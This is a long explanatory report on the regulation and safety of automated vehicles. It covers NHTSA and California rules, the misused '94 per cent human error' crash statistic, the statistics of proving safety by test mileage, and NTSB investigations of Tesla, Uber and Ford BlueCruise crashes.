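NHTSA agreed that no standard expressly required a steering wheel. If a standard's wording was the obstacle, NHTSA could amend it, which would take time, or Google could apply for an exemption by showing that its car was equally safe. NHTSA's answers applied only to the design Google had described, and the agency could revise them. In a statement quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Google says U.S. guidance crucial to development of self-driving cars*, the government called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove their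 vehicles met the standards.

Google also argued that giving passengers controls could be dangerous, because passengers might override a correct decision by the car. Its test drivers' record supports this slightly, since most of their interventions turned out to be unnecessary, though unnecessary interventions are not always harmful. NHTSA acknowledged the argument but did not decide whether it was right. When Google objected to a manual control for cancelling the turn signal, NHTSA replied that it could not resolve the issue just by interpreting the existing rule.

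NHTSA attributed the legal uncertainty to "Google's design decisions", meaning its removal of the driver's controls. A company could therefore avoid much of this uncertainty by putting the same software in a conventional car and leaving the driver's seat empty.

The letter was part of a wider change at NHTSA. In an update to its 2013 policy, NHTSA (2016) promised to remove obstacles to technologies that could save lives. That September, the U.S. Department of Transportation published a broader policy that listed interpretations and exemptions among the ways to accommodate unusual designs.

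### California's reversal

California's DMV held workshops on its draft in early 2016 and released a revision on 30 September, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2018). The revision would allow advanced self-driving cars without a human driver or a steering wheel, Fortune (2016) reported. A coalition that included Google, Ford and Volvo still complained that the state's approach could greatly delay the benefits of self-driving cars.

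California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (March 2017) explains that the department had considered banning driverless tests, but decided to allow them because the technology was advancing rapidly and might help people get around. Those reasons are closer to Google's argument about people who cannot drive than to its argument about inattentive drivers. The DMV also abandoned a road test by independent examiners that it had proposed in 2015, because it could not devise a passing standard that all the examiners would apply.

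Under the proposal, a driverless test car would still need a communication link to a remote operator, who could speak to any passengers if something went wrong. Cars with unconventional designs would also need a federal exemption, so a company that removed the steering wheel would still face the obstacles described in NHTSA's letter.

California approved the final rules on 26 February 2018, and the DMV could grant driverless permits from 2 April, according to O'Melveny's *California Finalizes Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). In October Waymo received the first permit for driverless testing, after more than ten million miles of automated driving (Waymo, 2018).

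California still requires a person at the wheel in the early stages. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer the vehicle to the public (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The 2015 draft would have required the customer to watch the car, a job now done by a tester.

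## The claim that drivers cause almost all crashes

Google based its case for removing the driver partly on how some of its employees behaved. Other supporters of automated vehicles relied on a much broader statistic, that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes. The figure comes from a careful government survey that did not measure causes, so it does not show that cars without human drivers would avoid nearly all crashes.

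### How investigators counted

In the 1970s, researchers at Indiana University studied crashes in Monroe County, Indiana, at three levels of detail (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1979, *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents*). They gathered police reports for the whole county and sent technicians to 2,258 crashes soon after they happened. A team of specialists from several fields then examined 420 of those crashes in depth and could name more than one cause for each.

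The specialists named at least one human factor as a probable cause in 92.6 per cent of the crashes. Common ones were failing to look properly, driving too fast and not paying attention. They also named something in the surroundings, such as a blocked view or a slick road, in 33.8 per cent, and a vehicle fault in 12.6 per cent. These shares add up to 139 per cent because many crashes had more than one cause. Since only 7.4 per cent had no human cause, at least 26.4 per cent had both a human and an environmental cause.

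The study covered one small area, and by 2005 it was badly out of date. Congress therefore authorised a national survey, described in NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008). Researchers listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before the police cleared it, to interview drivers while their memories were fresh. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance crew had set out for it, and at least one car or other light vehicle needed towing. NHTSA weighted 5,471 crashes to represent about 2.2 million nationwide.

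The researchers reduced each crash to a short chain of events. One of these, the *critical event*, made the collision imminent. It might be a car crossing into another lane, for example. The *critical reason* was the immediate reason for that event, and often the last failure in the chain. They normally chose one critical reason per crash and assigned it to a driver, a vehicle or the surroundings. They listed anything else they found as an associated factor, without judging whether it had contributed.

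In one of NHTSA's examples, a pickup truck was overtaking a minivan in heavy rain on a curving urban highway. The truck's rear tyres had 1/32 inch (0.8 mm) of tread left. When the driver changed down a gear and accelerated, the back of the truck slid, and the truck hit a concrete barrier and then the minivan. NHTSA chose this case to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, but the critical reason was a driver error, going too fast for the conditions. In another case, a driver went through a stop sign completely covered by leaves and branches, and the researchers assigned the critical reason to the road. NHTSA acknowledged that such choices could be subjective.

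The familiar percentage appeared in a short memo, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015). It put the drivers' share of critical reasons at 94 per cent, give or take 2.2 points. (The totals in the 2008 report give 93 per cent.)

| | Indiana study | NHTSA survey |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes examined | 420 in depth, in one county | 5,471, from a national sample |
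| What investigators recorded | Every probable cause they found | Normally one critical reason |
| Human or driver | 92.6% | 94% |
| Road, weather and other surroundings | 33.8% | 2% |
| Vehicle | 12.6% | 2% |
| Unknown | Not a separate category | 2% |

The human share is almost the same in both studies, but the share attributed to the surroundings is far lower in the second. The studies covered different roads and used different definitions, but the counting rule probably explains much of the drop. The driver is usually the last one who could have prevented a crash, so attributing it to the last failure usually means attributing it to the driver. NHTSA's researchers did record a road-related factor, most often a wet or slick surface, for 16 per cent of the vehicles. They were also likely to miss mechanical faults, because they inspected vehicles only from the outside.

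### From "critical reason" to "cause"

The 2015 memo warned that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and did not assign fault. Several NHTSA officials had earlier told Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who helped write the International Transport Forum's report, that they deliberately avoided talking about causes. Smith's *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* (2013) listed studies that found human error in 90 to 99 per cent of crashes. He thought this was a good starting point for discussing automation but a bad conclusion, partly because automation moves some of the error from the driver to the designer.

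Other officials left out the warning. According to TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, state agencies and the Department of Transportation under Secretary Elaine Chao said the memo found that 94 per cent of serious crashes were "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. NHTSA made the same claim on its website, in a section on automated vehicle safety. This wording presented the last failure as the cause. Calling the crashes "serious" also overstated their severity, since 48 per cent of the drivers in the survey were uninjured and fewer than 1 per cent died.

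Hedlund (2018) made a similar argument in *Preparing for Automated Vehicles*, a guide for states written for the Governors Highway Safety Association. Hedlund wrote that automated vehicles promised to reduce crashes enormously, "as over 90% of crashes involve driver error". The guide's advisory panel included Waymo's director of safety, a lawyer for an industry coalition, state officials and the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The word "involve" is accurate, but the sentence assumes that automation would prevent most crashes in which a driver made a mistake. Carmakers and technology companies also repeatedly promised drastic cuts in road deaths, according to CarSifu's *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows*. Wesley Hulshof, an engineer at the vehicle-testing firm Racelogic, put the claim bluntly in the press as "Remove the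 Human, Remove the Accident".

People also used the number in arguments unrelated to automation. In 2021, a Maine resident argued in testimony for the state legislature that vehicle inspections do not make roads safer. The resident attached NHTSA's memo and wrote that drivers caused 94 per cent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 per cent. The memo was poor evidence against inspections because, according to the memo itself, the researchers had not inspected the vehicles in detail.

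Critics had objected to the claim for years. Streetsblog (2020), a transport news site, complained that the Transportation Secretary and some organisations were ignoring NHTSA's warning. The most prominent critic was Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. In January 2022 she told the Associated Press that the claim was "dangerous" because it relieved everyone except drivers, including the Department, of responsibility. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), she said that automated vehicle companies had used the figure to argue that their cars would simply fix the problem.

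NHTSA removed the figure from its website within days of her first interview. Soon afterwards, the Department published a national strategy that adopted the Safe System approach, which aims to design roads and vehicles so that people's mistakes do not kill anyone.

Homendy was right that the survey did not show drivers to be solely to blame, but she offered no better number. The Indiana study, which did look for causes, found human factors in almost as many crashes. It is therefore reasonable to say that people contribute to the great majority of crashes, but preventing those crashes does not necessarily require removing the driver. When a car skids off a bend, investigators often find that the driver was going too fast, yet electronic stability control has prevented many such crashes with the driver still at the wheel. NHTSA ran the survey largely to help engineers develop and evaluate such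 aids.

### What better perception would prevent

A computer does not get drunk or look at a phone, but it might still drive too fast for the conditions or misjudge what another car will do. To see how much this matters, IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) reexamines more than 5,000 crashes from NHTSA's survey and sorts the drivers' errors into five categories. The researchers imagined that every vehicle drove itself, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, but took the same risks as people do.

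| Type of error | Examples | Would the imagined cars avoid the crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | Yes, if this was the only type of error (23% of crashes) |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | Yes (10% of crashes) |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's intentions | Not necessarily |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, driving aggressively, following too closely | Not necessarily (a factor in about 40% of crashes) |
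| Execution and performance | Overcorrecting, swerving the wrong way | Not necessarily |

Perceiving better than a human driver and never being incapacitated would therefore prevent about a third of crashes. To prevent more, IIHS argued, designers would have to put safety ahead of speed and passengers' preferences, for instance by making the car slow down where there are many pedestrians.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition of companies, non-profit groups and universities, replied that developers already intended to do this. Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent* quotes its statement, in which the coalition compared the finding to saying that "a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". The coalition said no developer had even hinted at letting passengers choose speed over safety. It expected computers to control the car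 much better than human drivers and so avoid many execution errors, which it said accounted for 23 per cent of crashes. It accepted that automated vehicles would not prevent every fatal crash.

The two sides disagreed less than it appeared from the headlines. IIHS's estimate depended on automated cars driving as people do, and the coalition replied that they would not. The estimate may be low even for a car that takes the same risks as people. A driver who follows too closely and then looks at a phone makes two types of error, so IIHS did not count such a crash as preventable by perception alone. A computer that never looked away might still have braked in time. On the other hand, sensors are not perfect, and for years automated cars will share the road with human drivers who can hit them.

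If a company programs its cars to be cautious, they will be slower and passengers may complain. The measured crash rates of driverless fleets can show what companies will choose, which old crash files cannot.

### The crashes that drivers prevent

The survey has a larger gap, because it includes only crashes. For this reason, Hulshof later withdrew the slogan about removing the human, and compared the mistake to one made about wartime aircraft. Analysts wanted to reinforce the places where returning planes had bullet holes, but the mathematician Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit elsewhere had not come back. Crash records have the opposite bias, because they include drivers' failures and omit their successes.

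The share of crashes caused by driver error doesn't show whether a computer would drive more safely. Suppose that drivers meet a million hazards, deal safely with 999,000 of them and crash in the other 1,000. Researchers might attribute 940 of those crashes to driver error. Suppose also that a computer, which never drinks or falls asleep, deals safely with 998,000 of the same hazards. None of its crashes would involve driver error, but it would crash twice as often. To know whether the computer is an improvement, we need the number of crashes per mile for each.

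People drive well by this measure. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 36,297 fatal crashes in 3.29 trillion miles of driving, or one every 91 million miles. The rate has since fallen, according to the agency's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) and *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026). The last two figures in the right-hand column assume that fatal crashes still kill 1.08 people on average, as they did in 2024.

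| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles per death | Miles per fatal crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.19 | 84 million | 91 million |
| 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 91 million | about 98 million |
| January to June 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | 98 million | about 106 million |

The full-year figure for 2025 is safer to use because the death rate is usually lower in the first half of the year. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 8,000 years to drive 98 million miles.

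In 2025 the estimated death rate ranged from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so a fleet in one city should be compared with local drivers rather than the national average. The average also includes drunk drivers, and crashes involving them caused 30 per cent of deaths in 2024. It is therefore an easier standard to meet than the competent and attentive driver in China's new rules.

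Because deaths are so rare, a company needs an enormous amount of driving to show that its cars cause fewer of them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their simplest case is a fleet that has no deaths at all. If the risk of a death in each mile is *r*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*). To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, the company must drive so far that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a death:

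*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a test distance of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover it. The 2025 rate gives almost the same distance. The lower rate for early 2026 gives 294 million miles, because the test gets longer as people drive more safely.

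A fleet with a true death rate 20 per cent below the human one would probably still fail this test. It would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 9 per cent chance of having none. To detect a 20 per cent improvement reliably, a company has to allow for some deaths and compare the rates. Kalra and Paddock estimated that this would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving by the same hundred cars. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before the public began to use them.

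Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner. American police recorded one crash for every 533,000 miles of driving in 2024, so the same formula requires only 1.6 million miles without a crash. But researchers have to use matching definitions of a crash. For example, NHTSA counts a collision between two cars once, but two companies would each report it. Minor crashes also don't reliably predict deaths, because the most common kinds of crash are not the deadliest.

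### Roads and vehicles that tolerate mistakes

The Safe System view is that people will always make mistakes, so road and vehicle designers should plan for them. In another case from NHTSA's survey, a driver turning left at traffic lights at night was dazzled by oncoming headlights and misjudged the gap in front of an approaching car. The researchers recorded a driver error. A highway engineer might instead ask why the junction required anyone to judge that gap in the dark, and install a separate green arrow for turning traffic.

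International comparisons suggest that road deaths depend on more than drivers' skill. Hulshof's figures for Britain in 2018 work out at about 184 million miles per death, compared with 88 million in the United States that year. Americans are unlikely to make twice as many mistakes per mile. Roads, speeds, vehicles, drinking and seat belt use may all contribute, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Seat belts are a simple example of tolerance, since they don't prevent a driver's error but make it less likely to kill.

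Lower speeds have a similar effect. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 14 metres in front of a car, and the driver takes one second to start braking firmly (7 metres per second squared). At 30 km/h the car stops after 13.3 metres, just short of the pedestrian. At 50 km/h, with an equally attentive driver, the car travels 13.9 metres before the brakes come on and hits the pedestrian at almost full speed.

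This view is compatible with automation. Emergency braking can compensate for a driver's lapse, and replacing the driver might be another way to do so. The government also still tries to change how people drive. NHTSA's current road safety campaign supports police enforcement against dangerous drivers, but it also helps ambulance crews give blood transfusions before crash victims reach hospital, which can save people regardless of who made the mistake.

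Homendy has continued to object to explanations that stop at human error, which in a complex system "isn’t a cause; it’s a consequence", as she said in a talk about an aviation accident (Homendy, 2026). The announcement of an earlier lecture, NASA's *True or False? 94% of Traffic Crashes Are Due to Human Error* (2023), said that automated systems are also subject to human error, because the people who build them can make mistakes. Other protections are therefore still useful when a computer drives. In the example of the pedestrian, a computer that began braking after 0.2 seconds would easily stop in time from 30 km/h, but from 50 km/h it would still hit the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

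## Crashes under supervised automation and the official response, 2016 to 2026

Investigators' files omit the hazards that supervising drivers handle safely, but they show, often second by second, how supervision fails. The first crash under supervised automation that the NTSB investigated happened in Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a Tesla hit a lorry crossing its path and the car's driver died. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention.

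### Mountain View, 2018

One morning in March 2018, Walter Huang, an engineer at Apple, was on his way to work in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. Near Mountain View, California, an exit lane splits off to the left of the motorway lane he was in. A widening triangle of paving separates the two lanes and ends at a concrete barrier. In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct the last ten seconds before the crash.

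Autopilot steered left into the triangle about 5.9 seconds before the impact, 171 metres from the barrier. Two seconds later the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it sped up from 62 mph towards the 75 mph Huang had set. It hit the end of the barrier at 71 mph. The collision warning and automatic brakes did not activate, because Tesla had not designed them to detect that kind of object. Huang did not brake or steer, and the car detected no force from his hands on the wheel during those six seconds.

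A driver watching the road would have had time to act. At 65 mph a car needs about 60 metres to stop under firm braking, so the driver would have had almost four seconds to start braking after the car began to drift. Steering back into the lane would also have prevented the crash. The NTSB concluded that a game on Huang's phone had most likely distracted him.

Autopilot had steered Huang's car towards the same spot only days earlier and he had corrected it, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. He had told relatives that this had happened several times. He therefore knew about the problem and could correct it, but a supervising driver has to catch the error every time. Someone who catches it 95 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of catching it on 20 commutes in a row.

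A crash cushion on the end of the barrier should have softened the impact. Another car had crushed it 11 days earlier, and the state had not repaired it. The NTSB thought Huang would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

### Tempe, 2018

Five days before Huang's crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, ran experimental software that Uber hoped would eventually drive without human help. Until then, a paid operator had to watch the road and correct the car, much as a Level 2 driver must.

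Bus & Motorcoach News reported that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car, travelling at about 45 mph, was then more than 110 metres away, nearly four times the distance it needed to stop. But the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and by then braking could not prevent the collision.

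Uber had also weakened the car's other safeguards. Its software waited a second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The company had switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to prevent stop-and-go driving, according to Streetsblog USA (2019), and relied on an alarm to alert the operator.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards a phone, and police found that she had been watching a television talent show. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that she had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes before the crash, less than the half-hour in which accuracy fell in Mackworth's clock test. But her behaviour hardly fits a decline in attention over time, because she had chosen to watch something else.

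### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

Ford's BlueCruise, another Level 2 system, had two safeguards that Autopilot lacked in 2018. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel only on certain mapped motorways, and a camera on the steering column checked where they were looking. Even so, two Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles eight days apart in early 2024, killing three people. The NTSB published its investigation of both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

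In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped at night in the middle lane of a motorway. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself had braked. The road was straight and lit, and an approaching driver could see the Honda from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had just swerved around the Honda.

The car failed to brake partly because of a design choice. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control did not slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors had earlier detected it moving, a limit Ford set to avoid false braking. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to recognise a stopped vehicle at night and at such speed, so in practice the driver was the only protection against a stopped car.

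The driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last half-minute before the crash, the car twice sounded an alert because he had looked away for at least five seconds. In the final five seconds he looked mostly at the screen and glanced at the road several times, for about one second in total, but the monitoring system still classed him as attentive.

Any look at the road lasting 0.2 seconds reset the five-second alert timer. A driver could in principle look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole trip without an alert. Such a driver would watch the road 4 per cent of the time and, at 75 mph, would travel 160 metres between glances.

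In Philadelphia, two cars had stopped in the left lane of a motorway at about 3 a.m., one broken down and the other apparently there to help. The Ford came through the roadworks at 72 mph, where the limit was 45. Its driver was facing forwards for the last five seconds, which met the monitoring system's criteria, but an image from the system's camera shows her holding what looks like a phone in her line of sight to the road. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit.

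Speed made the driver's job much harder. The road's shape limited the view to about 160 metres. A driver who saw the stopped cars from that distance would have 2.8 seconds to start braking firmly at 71 mph, compared with 6.5 seconds at 45 mph. The Ford's driver probably had even less time, because a car ahead may have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them. The Ford's sensors detected the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before the crash.

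### How NTSB assigned cause

For each crash, NTSB names a probable cause and lists whatever else contributed.

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain View | Autopilot steered out of the lane, and the driver did not respond because of distraction and overreliance | Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver |
| Tempe | The operator did not watch the road because of her phone | Uber's poor assessment of risk and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired, and weak state oversight |
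| San Antonio | The driver did not respond because of distraction and overreliance | The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position |
| Philadelphia | The driver did not respond because of alcohol, distraction and overreliance | Speeding, and Ford's failure to make its speed-limit system restrain BlueCruise |

Every probable cause includes a person's failure to respond, but only Mountain View's also includes the machine's failure. One explanation is that Autopilot steered Huang towards a barrier, whereas the Fords kept going. A Level 2 car that misses a stopped vehicle has not malfunctioned by its own specification, since the driver is supposed to deal with it. Ford accurately told CNN that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That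 is a weak defence of the design, because a car that works as intended can still depend on something people do unreliably.

### Recommendations and defect inquiries

NTSB and NHTSA took very different approaches to Level 2 systems. NHTSA can write safety standards and force recalls, but NTSB can't order a carmaker to do anything.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop their systems from working in conditions they were not designed for, and to find a better way to tell whether drivers were paying attention. Autopilot inferred attention from force on the steering wheel. On the Williston trip, it was on for 37 minutes but detected force for only 25 seconds. Five carmakers explained what they were doing about the first request, but Tesla did not formally respond.

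Tesla had designed Autopilot's steering for divided highways without cross-traffic, but drivers could use it wherever it detected lane markings. The company later told NTSB that limits on where it worked did not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where to use it. This is consistent with SAE's definitions, which don't require Level 2 features to enforce their own limits. An attentive driver can also manage on most roads. NTSB objected that drivers would predictably be inattentive, and that Tesla had therefore built "a system designed to fail".

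A crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 supported NTSB's view. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a road with dozens of side roads and driveways, killing the Tesla's driver. The circumstances were very similar to those in Williston. NTSB had asked NHTSA to check that carmakers limited where their systems worked, and thought such checks might have prevented the second crash.

NHTSA had replied that it had no plans for such checks and would act if it found a pattern of defects. There was a reasonable case for this, since carmakers change their software every few weeks and the Department of Transportation feared that detailed rules would stifle innovation. The law on defects also covers more than faulty components. NHTSA's guidance recognised that a partly automated car could pose an unreasonable risk if it failed to allow for distracted drivers, even if every component worked.

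NTSB called NHTSA's approach "misguided" because it relied on waiting for problems to occur. NHTSA had opened a defect inquiry into Autopilot in June 2016 and closed it the following January without finding a defect. According to NTSB, the inquiry did not evaluate how well Tesla's alerts kept drivers attentive or how often drivers misused the system.

NTSB again asked for federal action in its March 2026 decision on the BlueCruise crashes. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring and recorders that capture what a Level 2 system was doing before a crash. It also asked the Department for design guidelines, including maximum speeds, and asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. According to Shepardson, NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

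### What crash reports can show

Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. They must report a fatal crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA can use the reports to notice patterns, but only among crashes the carmakers know about.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee came across the driver's post on an internet forum. The data Ford's cars sent to the company did not show whether an airbag had gone off. Of the 35 incidents Ford reported up to December 2025, the recorded source was the driver or a representative for 16 and Ford's own wireless data for only two. The NTSB concluded that the national database was probably incomplete. A carmaker whose cars report crashes to it automatically could therefore look more dangerous than one that rarely learns of them.

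The public also sees only part of what carmakers report. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey highway and killed an oncoming driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) says Tesla told NHTSA that its driver assistance was "Verified Engaged", but the public version of Tesla's report is partly redacted. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases from the same records. These reports establish that a system was on shortly before a death, but not that it caused the crash or what the driver was doing.

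### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened a second Autopilot inquiry in August 2021, after a series of Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. The inquiry led to a December 2023 recall of about two million cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States with Autopilot's steering feature. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall.

Tesla sent the remedy as a software update, so owners did not have to take their cars anywhere. The update made the alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could temporarily lose the feature. The NTSB had wanted Tesla to confine automatic steering to the roads it was designed for, but the update did not do this.

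By the time NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 reported crashes and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse played a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that let drivers do so little, which was close to what NTSB had argued in 2017.

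On the same day, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and drivers could leave some of the changes off or easily reverse them. Software recalls are quick to deliver, but it can be hard to tell whether they have changed drivers' behavior.

### The Full Self-Driving inquiries

Tesla's more advanced system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also handles junctions and city streets. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system. Tesla added "Supervised" after regulators and others complained that the original name was misleading.

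By late 2026 NHTSA had two major inquiries into Tesla's self-driving feature. The first began in 2024, after crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the system had not warned the driver to take control. In March 2026 (the date given in Emirates 24|7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*), NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that can precede a recall, covering 3.2 million cars. In July 2026 the Associated Press described a recall in this case as possible. The second inquiry began in 2025 and concerned 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws. These incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

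The two inquiries raise different questions about the driver. In fog, the driver may have no more warning than the car does. When a car is about to run a red light, an attentive driver may see the signal clearly but still has to realise that the car will not stop.

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, left a residential street at more than 70 mph, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Tesla's head of artificial intelligence replied that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and was still pressing it after the impact, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

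The car's data supported Tesla on the main point. NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The speed limit was 30 mph. NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause, although some headlines treated the override as a finding that the driver was to blame. The data do not show why the driver pressed the pedal, and a medical emergency, a pedal mix-up and a deliberate decision would all leave a similar record.

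The Katy crash also shows why a count of crashes with the system "engaged" can be misleading. The crash belongs in such a count, but so far there is little reason to think the software caused it.

### Whether supervised automation reduces crashes

Investigators choose cases because someone died or the technology is new, so their files can't show whether cars under supervised automation crash more often than others. Comparing crash rates for similar driving could show this. Tesla has published its own crash figures for years, and those for the third quarter of 2024 were typical.

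| Type of driving | Miles per crash, according to Tesla |
|---|---|
| Teslas using Autopilot | 7.08 million |
| Teslas not using Autopilot | 1.29 million |
| All cars in the United States (2022) | About 670,000 |

The national figure is a poor comparison because it includes minor crashes reported to the police, while Tesla generally counted only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint. Cars on American roads are also much older on average than Teslas and often lack automatic emergency braking, so the comparison credits Autopilot with safety benefits that come from other equipment.

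Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes some of these problems but does not account for the type of road. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose, hypothetically, that drivers crash once every 3 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, and that the automation has no effect. If 90 per cent of the miles driven with the system on are on motorways, the cars crash once every 2.5 million miles with it on. If only 30 per cent of the other miles are on motorways, they crash once every 1.25 million miles with it off. The system would then appear to halve the risk, when the difference came entirely from the type of road.

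The gap in Tesla's figures is more than fivefold, so on these assumptions road type would explain only part of it. Drivers also choose when to use the system. They may switch it off in heavy traffic, in bad weather or on confusing roads, so the most difficult miles count as manual driving. The people who use it most may also differ from other owners in age or in how carefully they drive. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

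Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds before impact, so a driver who grabs the wheel at the last moment does not remove the crash from the total. In November 2025 it also published figures for Full Self-Driving, which people use on city streets as well as highways. It reported about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for American drivers in general. The wider range of roads makes this a somewhat better comparison than the Autopilot figures, but it still compares new cars with attentive owners to everyone else. Because a person supervises every mile, the result also measures the driver and the software together.

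The best-known official figure in Autopilot's favour came from NHTSA. In closing its first inquiry in January 2017, it reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed automatic steering, from 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles to 0.8. NHTSA compared cars before and after installation, whether or not drivers were using the feature.

A small research firm, Quality Control Systems, sued to obtain the data and published its analysis in 2019. The firm found that for many cars the mileage before installation was missing or incomplete, and that NHTSA had left out those miles while still counting the crashes. For example, 13 crashes in 13 million miles is a rate of 1 per million miles, but if 3 million of those miles are missing, the rate appears to be 1.3, which makes any later period look better by comparison.

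Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage data. Among those, the firm found that the crash rate rose by 59 per cent after installation. These cars were a small and perhaps unusual part of the fleet, so the increase is not good evidence that automatic steering was dangerous. But it does mean that the 40 per cent figure can't support the claim that the feature made the cars safer. NHTSA had said in 2018 that it had not assessed how effective the feature was.

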